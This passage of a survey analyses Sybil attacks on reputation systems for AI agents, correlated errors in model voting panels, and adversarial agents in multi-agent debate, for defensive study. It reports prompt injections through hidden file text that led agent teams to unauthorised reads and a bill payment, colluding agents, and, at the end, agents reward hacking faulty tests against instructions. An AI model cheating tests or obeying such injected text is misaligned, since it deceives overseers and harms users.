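Alvisi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and also test how many attack links would hide the fakes. They attached an identical copy made of fakes to the Facebook sample and measured *conductance*, which is low when some large group has few links to the rest. When real users accepted 1% of the attempted friendships, giving 8,119 attack links, conductance fell from 0.020 in the honest network to 0.005, which revealed the bottleneck. When they accepted 10%, giving 81,434 attack links, conductance stayed at 0.020. The defence therefore depends on how readily people accept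 strangers' requests, which its designers don't control.

The fakes on RenRen, a Chinese social network, were cruder than those in the theory. Most of them befriended real users instead of forming a region of their own. A limit of ten fakes per attack link is useless if every fake has several links. Alvisi and colleagues found that the most advanced defences failed against such attacks unless simple checks removed the crude fakes first. They recommend that, instead of trying to classify every account, an honest user draw up a list of trustworthy accounts nearby, where the honest region is more likely to be well mixed. Such a list is enough for choosing a few partners for a task, but not for counting a national vote.

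### Starting again under a new name

A member with a bad reputation can also abandon that identity and register a new one, which is known as *whitewashing*. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2011) treats this as a separate strategic threat from fake feedback. Whitewashing needs only one identity at a time, so a limit on simultaneous identities doesn't stop it.

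The usual defence is to make newcomers earn trust. Suppose a seller could steal £200 by failing to deliver one large order. If a new name must first complete 50 small orders, each earning £5 less than the seller could make elsewhere, a fresh start costs £250, which is more than the theft would gain. But every honest newcomer also loses £250. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick described this in 2001 as the social cost of cheap pseudonyms. An entry fee has the same drawback. Giving each person only one name avoids this loss, but the issuer must be able to recognise people who already have one.

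EigenTrust uses an extreme form of the usual defence. It counts negative trust as zero, so a known cheat and a stranger both have zero reputation, and the cheat gains nothing by changing names. To give strangers a chance, Kamvar and colleagues send 10% of downloads to members with zero reputation. An adversary can then fill this pool with thousands of names and discard each name after sending one fake file from it. This puts up to a tenth of downloads at risk, and honest newcomers are so outnumbered that almost nobody picks them. The suggested remedy is a CAPTCHA or another barrier to entry.

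Weighted voting has the same problem if sources can join late. The limit of 88 mistakes assumed that all 100 million sources were present from the start. Once the best honest source has made ten mistakes, its weight is 1/1,024. If newcomers start with a weight of 1, one new liar outvotes a thousand sources with that weight, and can regain its full weight after each lie by rejoining under a new name. Newcomers therefore have to start with much less weight than established sources.

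### Counting AI agents

An AI agent is easier to copy than a person's online persona, because the copy can also hold conversations and do work. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) assumes in its threat model that an adversary can duplicate agents at negligible cost.

On Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, the number of registered agents was a poor measure of how many people or active agents took part. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) cites an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Nothing stopped a script from registering accounts in bulk. Only about 185,000 agents posted or commented during the study's data collection. The average also doesn't show whether one person could control a vote. If all but one of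 the 17,000 people had a single agent, the remaining person would control 99% of the accounts.

Moltbook doesn't check that its members are agents, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), so some may be people. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that agents must solve a CAPTCHA to post. Because agents can solve it, the CAPTCHA no longer limits posting by requiring human attention, and at best adds a little computation to each post.

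### Ratings for sale at a fraction of a cent

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard that lets agents from different organisations find and rate one another through public registries on blockchains. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all of its registrations and ratings on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. They found more than 170,000 registered agents, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service.

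The registry can return the mean of an agent's ratings, and accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought its mean to zero. Capping ratings at 100 helps only a little. To raise the mean of n ratings from m to a target τ, an adversary needs

n(τ − m)/(100 − τ)

ratings of 100, rounded up. For a target of 90, the median agent on each blockchain needed just one. A rating typically cost $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. The median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments that the study could trace, about 259 times the cost of the attack.

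Xiong and colleagues recommend a median or trimmed mean, among other changes. That would stop a single extreme rating from distorting the score, but an adversary could still control a median by buying enough identities to outnumber the other raters. At Base's price, outnumbering all 1,552 ratings of the most-rated agent would cost about $4.

The registry's one built-in defence stops an agent's owner or authorised operator from rating the agent, but the owner can get round this by opening another account. The standard's designers warn that unfiltered averages are open to Sybil attacks and leave users to choose which reviewers to count. They expected others to build systems for rating the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues say these don't yet exist. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or task.

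The study estimated how many reviewers were fake by tracing who first funded each reviewer's account and grouping accounts with a common source.

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged as Sybils | Rated agents left with no ratings after removing them |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% |

These figures are estimates of coordination, since accounts funded from the same source aren't necessarily controlled by the same person. An exchange that pays out to thousands of unrelated customers could create the same pattern, while a careful adversary can avoid it by funding each account through a different route. The largest flagged groups behaved like automated campaigns, moving from agent to agent with the same scores and labels. Their purpose is less clear, because among agents that still had ratings after the flagged reviews were removed,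 those reviews had typically raised scores by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

### Limiting losses instead of detecting fakes

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies the flow idea to payments between agents. A buyer can pay a seller only if links of trust with enough spare capacity connect them, and the payment reserves that capacity. If the buyer is satisfied, the system releases the capacity and adds a direct link from buyer to seller worth the amount paid. If the buyer complains, the system permanently removes the capacity along the route. At any time, honest agents' possible losses to adversarial sellers are therefore limited to the total capacity of the links from honest agents to adversarial ones.

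New sellers have no links, so AgentValve lets them buy one from a *TrustRoot*, an agent the designers assume is honest. A non-refundable fee of $10 buys $10 of capacity. This deals with whitewashing, because a new name costs as much as a seller can immediately steal with it. Honest newcomers pay the fee too, but they can then earn more capacity by satisfying customers.

Adversarial buyers can also destroy trust between honest agents by complaining about good service. They first need links into the honest region, which they get only by paying honest sellers. If a route can have at most H links, each dollar they have paid can destroy at most H − 1 dollars of capacity between honest agents. With H = 4, an adversary that spends $100 can destroy up to $300 of capacity.

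In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the limit. This mainly confirms that the program matches the proof, since the formula doesn't depend on the number of fakes. Approving a typical payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21, which is little for a $50 job but more than many agents on Base charge.

The limit doesn't guarantee small losses. A seller that completes twenty $5 jobs well gains $100 of capacity, and can then take $100 and deliver nothing. Honest agents may also extend new trust after each loss, so losses can add up. If a buyer doesn't complain before the deadline, the system treats the result as neutral and releases the capacity, so a thief can use it again. Zhang and colleagues assume that honest buyers always respond in time.

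### Borrowing a reputation from another skill

A single score can mislead even without fakes, because an agent that is good at organising music may be bad at making payments. Xia and Wang study reputations kept separately for each skill. Records for any one skill are often short, so their method borrows evidence from related skills. With one related skill, an agent's estimated success rate is

(n₁o₁ + βn₂o₂)/(n₁ + βn₂),

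where n₁ and o₁ are its number of attempts and success rate at the skill in question, n₂ and o₂ are the same for the related skill, and β sets how much to borrow. In tests on the records of 14 AI agents, keeping separate scores brought a small improvement.

The borrowing also lets an adversary use success at an easy task to build a reputation in a different skill. If an agent has never tried that skill, n₁ is zero and β cancels out, so the estimate is o₂ however small β is. One success at an easy related task then gives the agent a perfect score of 1, ahead of an honest specialist with 94 successes in 100 attempts. Xia and Wang measure the damage by *regret*, the gap in true success rate between the best agent for each task and the one chosen. In their experiments, a single easy episode raised regret from 0 to 0.94, nearly the worst possible value.

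Xia and Wang find that borrowing no evidence from related tasks for agents with no direct record limits the attack but doesn't remove it. An agent that fails its only payment task but completes 1,000 easy related tasks still gets an estimated success rate of 0.99 on payment tasks when β = 0.1. The adversary now has to pay for those related tasks, but checking that each record is genuine doesn't help, because the successes are real.

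### Tying agents to people

If one person can easily create many agents, a receiver can count the people responsible for agents instead of the agents themselves. Xiong and colleagues recommend capping the influence of each responsible person or organisation, rather than of each account. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks the owner's identity documents and biometrics, records which agents belong to that owner, and uses cryptographic proofs to show that an agent is running the program its owner registered. Ramil and colleagues similarly link each agent's authority to an accountable person. An owner may still have many agents, so these schemes stop Sybil attacks only if the receiver also limits each owner's total weight.

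Such standards are at an early stage. Xia, Li and colleagues found in *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) that only two of the 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI agents were final, although developers often use drafts.

Even a perfect count of owners wouldn't put a limit on f, the number of adversarial sources. *When Agents Talk* warns that a few malicious people can influence large numbers of other people's agents at once, often without the owners' knowledge.

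## Independent failure: panels of AI models that answer separately

Suppose a company asks nine language models the same question, without showing any of them the others' answers, and takes the most common reply. Because one model's mistake can't mislead another, classical voting theory fits this arrangement better than it fits a team whose members confer. Developers often use such panels as *judges*, which score the answers of other AI systems or pick the better of two. How much a panel improves on one model depends largely on whether its members fail on the same questions.

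### The jury theorem

The usual argument for asking several models is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It applies to a vote between two options in which voters err independently and each is right with the same probability p above one half. Under these conditions, the majority is almost certain to be right if there are enough voters. At p = 0.7, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 90% with nine and over 99.99% with 99.

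Keeping voters apart doesn't make them independent. Jurors who never speak to each other may still believe the same lying witness, and language models that learned from similar web pages may repeat the same myth. One can try to keep the theorem by treating votes as independent once such common causes are held fixed. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the other condition, accuracy above one half, then tends to fail, because in some circumstances most voters are more likely to be wrong than right.

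For example, suppose 80% of questions are straightforward and each model gets 85% of those right. The other 20% contain a trap, and each model gets only 10% of those right. Each model is right 70% of the time overall. Even if the models err independently within each kind of question, a majority vote of nine models is right only 80% of the time, compared with 90% if their errors were independent across all questions. Adding models can't raise this above 80%, because a larger panel is more likely to get the trap questions wrong.

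### The effective number of votes

The correlation φ between two models' errors measures how much their failures overlap. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Suppose two models are each wrong on 30% of questions. If they failed independently, they would both be wrong on 9%. If they are both wrong on 17%, φ is (0.17 − 0.09)/(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.38.

Suppose k models have errors with the same variance v and a mean correlation φ. The variance of their average is v(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k, while the average of m independent models has variance v/m. Setting these equal and solving for m gives the *effective number of votes*:

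k/(1 + (k − 1)φ).

As k grows, this approaches 1/φ. With φ = 0.4, even a thousand models are worth only 2.5 independent votes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this for nine models from seven families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek. The models answered 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more likely of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled every item, and their most common label counted as correct.

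On MNLI the mean correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. To measure the effect of this overlap, Kohli simulated a panel whose members had the same error patterns as the real models at each of three difficulty levels but erred independently. The real panel fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of the simulated one on the three datasets. The table also includes RewardBench, where the models choose the better of two answers.

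| Dataset | Effective votes | Best single model | Real panel | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The best single model did about as well as the panel on MNLI and better on the rest, although a receiver would need questions with known answers to identify it. Differences in difficulty explained only 7% of the MNLI shortfall, but Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which is a rough guide to what language models find hard.

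Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it looked. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. A receiver can't tell these cases from ones where the panel is unanimously right. Frequent splits are normal in a good panel. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time will have at least two dissenters on 61% of questions, although the majority is almost always right. If a panel rarely splits, either the questions are easy or its members tend to make the same errors.

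Weighting the models by reliability hardly helped. On MNLI, weights based on each model's accuracy on items with known labels raised the panel's score from 72.0% to 72.2%, while Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates reliability without known labels, lowered it to 70.7%. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap on any dataset. Weights that accounted for the correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

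Kohli's conclusion that no weighting could extract a third independent vote from this panel is too strong, because the effective number of votes describes the variance of an average, and a panel's accuracy also depends on other things. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), three leading models with a combined total of only 1.4 effective votes reached 93.3% accuracy on RewardBench by majority vote, while a mixed panel of 11 models with 3.8 effective votes reached 91.5%.

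### Do clear questions have the same problem?

Kohli took a third of the items from those people disagreed about most. If 55 people chose one reading of a sentence and 45 chose another, a model that prefers the second counts as wrong. If nine models all prefer it, their choices count as nine correlated errors, although none of those choices is an obvious mistake.

Ambiguity doesn't explain most of the overlap. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes, and even less on RewardBench, which has fixed answers.

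Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, found similar overlap on four tasks with known answers. Twenty-eight models accepted or rejected factual claims, solutions to maths problems, short programs, and answers that might repeat a popular misconception. Li and Hai measured *latent correlation*, which differs from φ because it is the correlation between hidden scores that produce a vote when they cross a threshold. It averaged about 0.59 for open-weight models from different families. If each model is right 80% of the time, this corresponds to a φ of about 0.36, close to Kohli's figures.

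Li and Hai also derive how often an infinitely large majority would be wrong if every pair of models had the same latent correlation. For these values the probability is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(0.8)/√0.59) ≈ 0.14,

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. A single model is wrong 20% of the time, so an unlimited number of extra models removes less than a third of the errors.

A vote among more than two options also depends on whether models that fail choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. For 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Overlap was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate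 models from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Faulty answer keys may account for some of the overlap, since accurate models will all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong when the official answer is wrong.

Newer models still make correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues' three leading models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right on 91 to 93% of the RewardBench comparisons, but the mean correlation of their errors was 0.56, higher than among less accurate models.

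The pattern extends to specialist knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best one. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The study takes this as a sign that the models collectively knew the answer, but 15 random guesses among four options would include the right one about as often.

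Shared errors do less harm when the wrong answers can differ. If four of nine models find the right number and the other five each give a different wrong one, the right answer wins with less than half the votes. This helps with honest mistakes but not collusion, because five colluders can agree on the same wrong number.

Many developers save money by asking one model several times instead of asking several models. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) gave one model 50 olympiad-level maths problems, with eight attempts at each. By vote, the model solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. Telling the eight attempts to use different strategies made no clear difference, with scores of 38 to 40. Nitarach argues that this is because the attempts' errors were already negatively correlated. However, the paper's formula is applied to one problem at a time, and it always gives −1/(N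 − 1) when some of the N attempts succeed and others fail, so it can't show whether the errors were correlated.

A simpler explanation is that repeated attempts already vary at random, and with enough of them the vote settles on whatever answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, further attempts don't help. Li and Hai's results fit this: when they asked one model the same question several times, the median latent correlation was 1.00, and a majority vote over three attempts was barely better than a single attempt.

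### Replacing the average with a geometric median

Judges can also fail in ways that have little to do with the question. One may refuse to answer, give everything top marks, or reply in a format that the software can't read and records as zero. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, therefore treat a judge as a contaminated estimator. Each judge scores an answer on up to five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. Judge i's scores usually scatter around the true scores y, but with probability αᵢ they come from an arbitrary distribution with mean μᵢ. If N judges' scores are averaged, the bias is

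(1/N) Σᵢ αᵢ(μᵢ − y).

Acharya and colleagues conclude that the bias has no limit, however many judges there are, because μᵢ could take any value. This is true only if the receiver accepts scores outside the scale. If the scale runs from 0 to 4, software that rejects such scores keeps the bias in each quality to at most 4α, where α is the average of the αᵢ.

Their method, RoPoLL, replaces the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. The guarantee starts from a geometric fact. If at least a share 1 − a of the reports lie within a distance r of the truth, and a is below one half, the output lies within

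r(1 − a)/√(1 − 2a)

of the truth. With three judges, this means that if two are within r, the output is within 1.15r whatever the third reports.

The guarantee also gives a lower bound on the probability that enough reports are close, assuming that α is below one half and that competent judges' errors are independent, centred on the truth and no heavier-tailed than a normal distribution. For any margin β with α + β below one half, this probability is at least 1 − exp(−Nβ²/2). With three judges and α = 0.3, the lower bound is at most 6%, so the guarantee is very weak.

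A second version allows for correlated judges and replaces that probability with 1 − 1/(β²Nₑ), where Nₑ is the effective number of judges. Because β is below one half, the bound is above zero only if Nₑ exceeds four. Acharya and colleagues measured correlations of around 0.5, which limit a panel of any size to about two effective judges, so adding judges would never make the bound useful. They acknowledge that it gives little information about their three-member committees, which have 1.5 effective judges.

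The method was tested on 13 open-weight judges with 4 to 675 billion parameters, using three datasets and four committees of three. Each test replaced a chosen share of every judge's scores, up to 50%, with false ones.

| What replaced a judge's scores | Geometric median compared with plain averaging |
|---|---|
| Values far outside the scale | Error often hundreds of times lower |
| The minimum or maximum, at random for each quality | Error about 19% lower for one committee at a 30% rate |
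| All zeros, or the true scores reversed | Nearly the same |
| The true scores plus unbiased noise | Slightly worse |
| Nothing | Error up to 6.4% higher, typically about 1% |

The largest gains therefore came from an attack that a simple range check would stop. Acharya and colleagues injected all the corruptions themselves, independently for each judge and item, so the tests did not cover collusion or attacks that exploit a weakness the judges share. When each judge has a 30% chance of being corrupted, at least two of the three are corrupted 22% of the time, and the geometric median's guarantee then no longer holds. The natural failures they counted were unreadable replies, which averaged 0.6% on one dataset and 3.4% on another. Software can recognise and drop many of these before combining the scores.

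### Shared mistakes and shared compromise

Suppose an adversary has a 10% chance of compromising each of seven agents, and the attempts succeed or fail independently. The probability that it controls a majority is

Σⱼ₌₄⁷ C(7, j) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9⁷⁻ʲ ≈ 0.003,

where C(7, j) is the number of ways to choose j agents out of seven. If all seven run on one model and a single flaw in it exposes them all, the probability is 0.1, almost forty times higher. The vote then gives no protection, because the adversary gets either no agents or all of them.

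Partial sharing can be nearly as bad. A 1% chance of a flaw common to all seven otherwise independent agents raises the risk from 0.003 to about 0.013. If the agents use three models, split three, two and two, an adversary needs to compromise two models, which has a probability of 0.028. With a split of four, two and one, compromising the first model is enough, so the risk is 0.1 again.

Testing whether models make the same mistakes requires different evidence from testing whether one attack could compromise them all. A developer can estimate φ by testing models on questions with known answers, but these tests can't detect a hidden trigger that the questions don't contain. Models whose ordinary errors are uncorrelated may all follow instructions on the same poisoned web page. Two models with very similar errors may also run on separate systems, so that one stolen key wouldn't give an attacker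 access to both.

Shared mistakes still help an adversary. If three of seven honest agents would make the same mistake on a question, an adversary needs to compromise only one of the other four to produce a wrong majority. An adversary that can choose the question may not need to compromise any agents, because it can look for a question like the 51 that all nine of Kohli's models got wrong. Such questions are rare on average, but that doesn't protect a panel when the adversary can select them.

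### What diversity can and cannot restore

A designer can vary the models, the information they receive and the people or organisations that run them. Each kind of variation removes some shared causes of failure but leaves others.

| What differs | What no longer affects every agent | What may still affect every agent |
|---|---|---|
| Models | A flaw or backdoor in one model | Myths or poisoned documents in several models' training data |
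| Inputs | One poisoned page or misleading document | A misleading question, or separate pages that copy one source |
| Operators | One dishonest insider or stolen key | A model, tool or cloud service that all the operators buy |

The fact that two models come from different families is weak evidence that their errors differ. In Kohli's study, models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than models from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all cross-family. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the effective number of votes from 2.2 to 1.9. Rewording the prompt changed almost nothing, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

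Mixing strong and weak models makes errors more independent. Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six leading ones and doubled the effective number of votes on RewardBench, from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three best models did better voting without the others. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate one tested. Whether the extra independence makes up for the weaker votes therefore depends on the task, and Hossain and colleagues suggest checking each task with about 100 examples that have trusted answers.

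The effective number of votes can't replace that check. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues changed the reference answers to simulate a group of judges failing together. The implied effective number of votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority had become less reliable. Errors concentrated in one group can lower the average correlation across the whole panel.

If diversity makes compromises more independent, the risk to seven agents can fall from 0.1 back towards 0.003. Diversity can't protect a simple majority vote once more than half the agents are compromised, or help when no agent has the right answer.

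When an honest minority has the right answer, examining the agents' reasoning may recover it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, had another model compare the evidence at the points where agents' reasoning diverged. In tests with small models, this beat majority voting by about three percentage points on average. However, the receiver must then trust the comparing model, which may share the majority's mistake.

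A source that works differently can help more than another language model. Ma and Zhang gave three models 150 competition maths questions and took a vote over 16 responses to each (*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, 2026). When the vote was wrong, the right answer was often missing from all 16. More reasoning by the same model rarely changed the result, but running programs corrected more errors than it introduced at every level of agreement tested. Programs do arithmetic reliably, although a model that misreads the question can still write the wrong program.

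## Teams of AI agents that discuss before they decide

When agents discuss a question before voting on it, an adversarial agent can change honest agents' votes as well as cast its own. Suppose two of seven agents are adversarial and the other five all have the right answer. If they vote without talking, the right answer wins five to two. If the adversarial agents first persuade two honest agents, the right answer loses four to three, although the number of adversarial agents, f, is still two.

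The limit for large votes shows how much this can matter. Without discussion, a majority vote can bear a lying share of up to 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the probability that an honest agent is right. Suppose discussion leads a share s of the honest agents that were right to switch to the wrong answer, and a share g of those that were wrong to switch to the right one. Then p becomes

p′ = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g.

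With p = 0.8, the limit before discussion is 38%. If discussion corrects half of the honest agents' mistakes and misleads no one, p′ is 0.9 and the limit rises to 44%. If it misleads 30% of the honest agents that were right and corrects no one, p′ is 0.56 and the limit falls to 11%. Discussion also exposes all the agents to the same arguments, so their remaining errors are less likely to be independent.

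Classical agreement protocols avoid this problem because honest participants follow a fixed rule that a liar's messages can't change. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* objects that language models are random and their reasoning is opaque. Randomness alone isn't an obstacle, since some classical protocols also make random choices. The larger difference is that an agent given a general instruction to reach agreement decides for itself how to respond to each message.

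### A number game that often stalls

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tests whether AI agents can reach agreement through discussion. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number between 0 and 50, but no agent has a reason to prefer one number over another. In every round, each honest agent sends all the others a number and a justification, then votes on whether to stop. The discussion ends when two thirds of all the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. An agreement is valid if all the honest agents hold the same number and at least one of them started with it.

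Without adversaries, ordinary programs could agree immediately by all adopting the lowest number from the first round. The AI agents reached valid agreement in only 41.6% of 600 runs without adversaries. Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four agents succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of 16 only 33.3%. Telling the agents that adversaries might be present cut the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none.

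Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four adversaries to eight honest agents running on the larger model. Even one adversary sharply reduced the success rate. Most failures were of liveness rather than safety, because time ran out before the agents agreed. The stopping rule made such stalls easier to cause. With three adversaries, for example, eight of the 11 agents must vote to stop in the same round, so if the adversaries never do, all eight honest agents must. The adversaries could not equivocate, and ones that could might have done more damage.

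The problem seems to lie in how the agents respond. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026), agents using an even smaller model reached nearly perfect agreement in a similar game once software removed the extreme numbers. Stronger models may also do better without this filtering. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), agents with different preferences try to agree on a colour, and ChatGPT 5.6-sol was far less stubborn than older open-weight models. That game had no adversaries, so it doesn't show how the stronger model would perform against one.

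### Honest agents who change their minds

When a question has a right answer, an adversarial agent can try to persuade the others to reject it. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) had three agents debate multiple-choice questions for three rounds while one of them defended a wrong answer. All three agents, including the adversary, then chose the final answer by majority vote. Accuracy was between 10 and almost 40 percentage points lower than in debates among honest agents.

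Part of such a drop in accuracy requires no persuasion, because the adversary replaces an honest voter. If honest agents each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and err independently, replacing one of three with an adversary that always votes for the wrong answer cuts the majority's accuracy from 90% to 64%.

The change in accuracy from the first round to the last is a better measure of persuasion. Teams running on GPT-3.5 lost 20 to 30 points of accuracy over the rounds, depending on the test. For teams running on GPT-4o, the change ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 9, and the honest agents agreed with the adversary less at the end than at the start. Extending the debate to nine rounds didn't correct teams that had reached the wrong answer, because agents that had adopted it kept it.

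Model size made a similar difference in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), which measured how often a model goes along with seven peers who give a wrong answer. Models with at most 4 billion parameters went along 28% of the time, compared with 10% for models with 7 to 14 billion and 7% for models with at least 27 billion. When one of the seven peers gave the right answer instead, the large models conformed less, but the smaller ones didn't. The smaller models largely stopped conforming only when about half of the peers opposed the wrong answer.

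Groups can also mislead themselves. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) simulated populations of up to 10,000 agents and found that, with four of the eight models tested, the populations became confident in false claims. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that one adversarial agent among four running on a small model cut debate accuracy from 69% to 25%, and that retraining the honest agents largely removed the effect.

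### An orchestrator that reads the arguments

Many teams let an orchestrator write the final answer instead of taking a vote. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a team of five agents and an orchestrator, all running on GPT-4o. Each agent answered a question with reasons and evidence, read the others' replies, and revised its own once. The orchestrator then read the five final replies and decided.

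When three of the five agents colluded on a wrong answer, a majority vote would have chosen that answer on every question. The orchestrator was wrong on 15 of the 53 questions (28.3%) that the team had answered correctly without an attack. Only 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one.

The limit of one half for votes doesn't apply here because the orchestrator can use more than the agents' answers. In one test, forged documents led three agents to say that John Clarke had won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics. The other two named John Clauser, who did share it. No agent changed its answer, and the orchestrator chose Clauser because it judged the sources for Clarke unreliable. GPT-4o may also have known the winner from its training. An orchestrator that knows nothing about a question and can't judge the evidence can only count replies.

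Reading the arguments can reduce accuracy when liars are a minority. A single adversary flipped 15% of the correct answers, although it could not have outvoted four honest agents who agreed. An orchestrator can also lose the right answer when honest agents only become less sure of it. When asked which film had earned the most worldwide, three colluders said *Avengers: Endgame* and two honest agents said *Avatar*. After the discussion, the honest agents called the evidence inconclusive or ambiguous, and the orchestrator chose *Avengers: Endgame*, citing the three agents who agreed. Counting only the agents that adopt a lie misses this influence.

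Other strategies worked less well. Three adversaries who each chose their own wrong answer flipped 11% of the correct answers, and three who equivocated flipped 6%. Equivocation can't produce conflicting decisions here because only the orchestrator decides, and inconsistent lies don't give the orchestrator a single wrong answer to settle on. Colluders succeeded about as often with two or three rounds of debate as with one.

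Stronger models resisted the colluders better. With GPT-5 throughout the team, the share of flipped answers fell from 28.3% to 6.9%, and with GPT-6 Astra it fell to 3.3%, or two of 61. Some answers flip even when no agent tries to change them, because language models' outputs vary from run to run. When the adversaries in the GPT-4o team pursued other goals, 2 to 4% of its correct answers still flipped, so the flips with GPT-6 Astra may be mostly noise.

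### Answers compete, but actions add up

Liu and colleagues also measured whether attacks led to actions that the task didn't authorise, such as reading a private file or sending money. When the three colluders in the GPT-4o team pushed for an unauthorised read instead of a wrong answer, unauthorised operations occurred in 100% of the tasks. The rate was 96% when they pushed for an unauthorised write.

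A question has one final answer, so a wrong answer must displace the right one. An extra action doesn't have to displace anything, because an orchestrator can do what the user asked and also what one agent suggested. More agents also give an attack more chances to succeed. In one set of office, travel and banking tasks, text hidden in a file asked the agents to read a second file. Unauthorised operations occurred in about 50% of the tasks with a single agent and 96% with the team. Five agents with separate 50% chances of obeying would give

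1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%,

so the higher rate needn't involve any persuasion.

In one banking task, though, the discussion clearly made things worse. The user asked only for a change of address, but hidden text directed the agents to a bill that contained payment instructions. An agent working alone read the bill and changed only the address. In a team of five, two agents at first recommended paying the bill. After one round of discussion all five did, and the orchestrator sent the money. The adversary controlled none of the agents, and the hidden text contained no request for payment.

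In two of the logged runs, the unauthorised action was harmless because the orchestrator only saved its analysis or answer in a new file. The totals therefore overstate the damage, but they still show that a team can resist wrong answers much better than unwanted actions.

### Cheating that spreads

An agent persuaded of a wrong answer is still honest in the strict sense, because it follows the procedure. But if agents start breaking the rules because others do, f grows. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong result, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code to fit particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete.

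Agents running on gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing that an automated check had accepted a teammate's cheat. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw one in the record still cheated. Agents may have cheated partly because the record made cheating seem permitted and partly because it showed them how to pass the faulty test.

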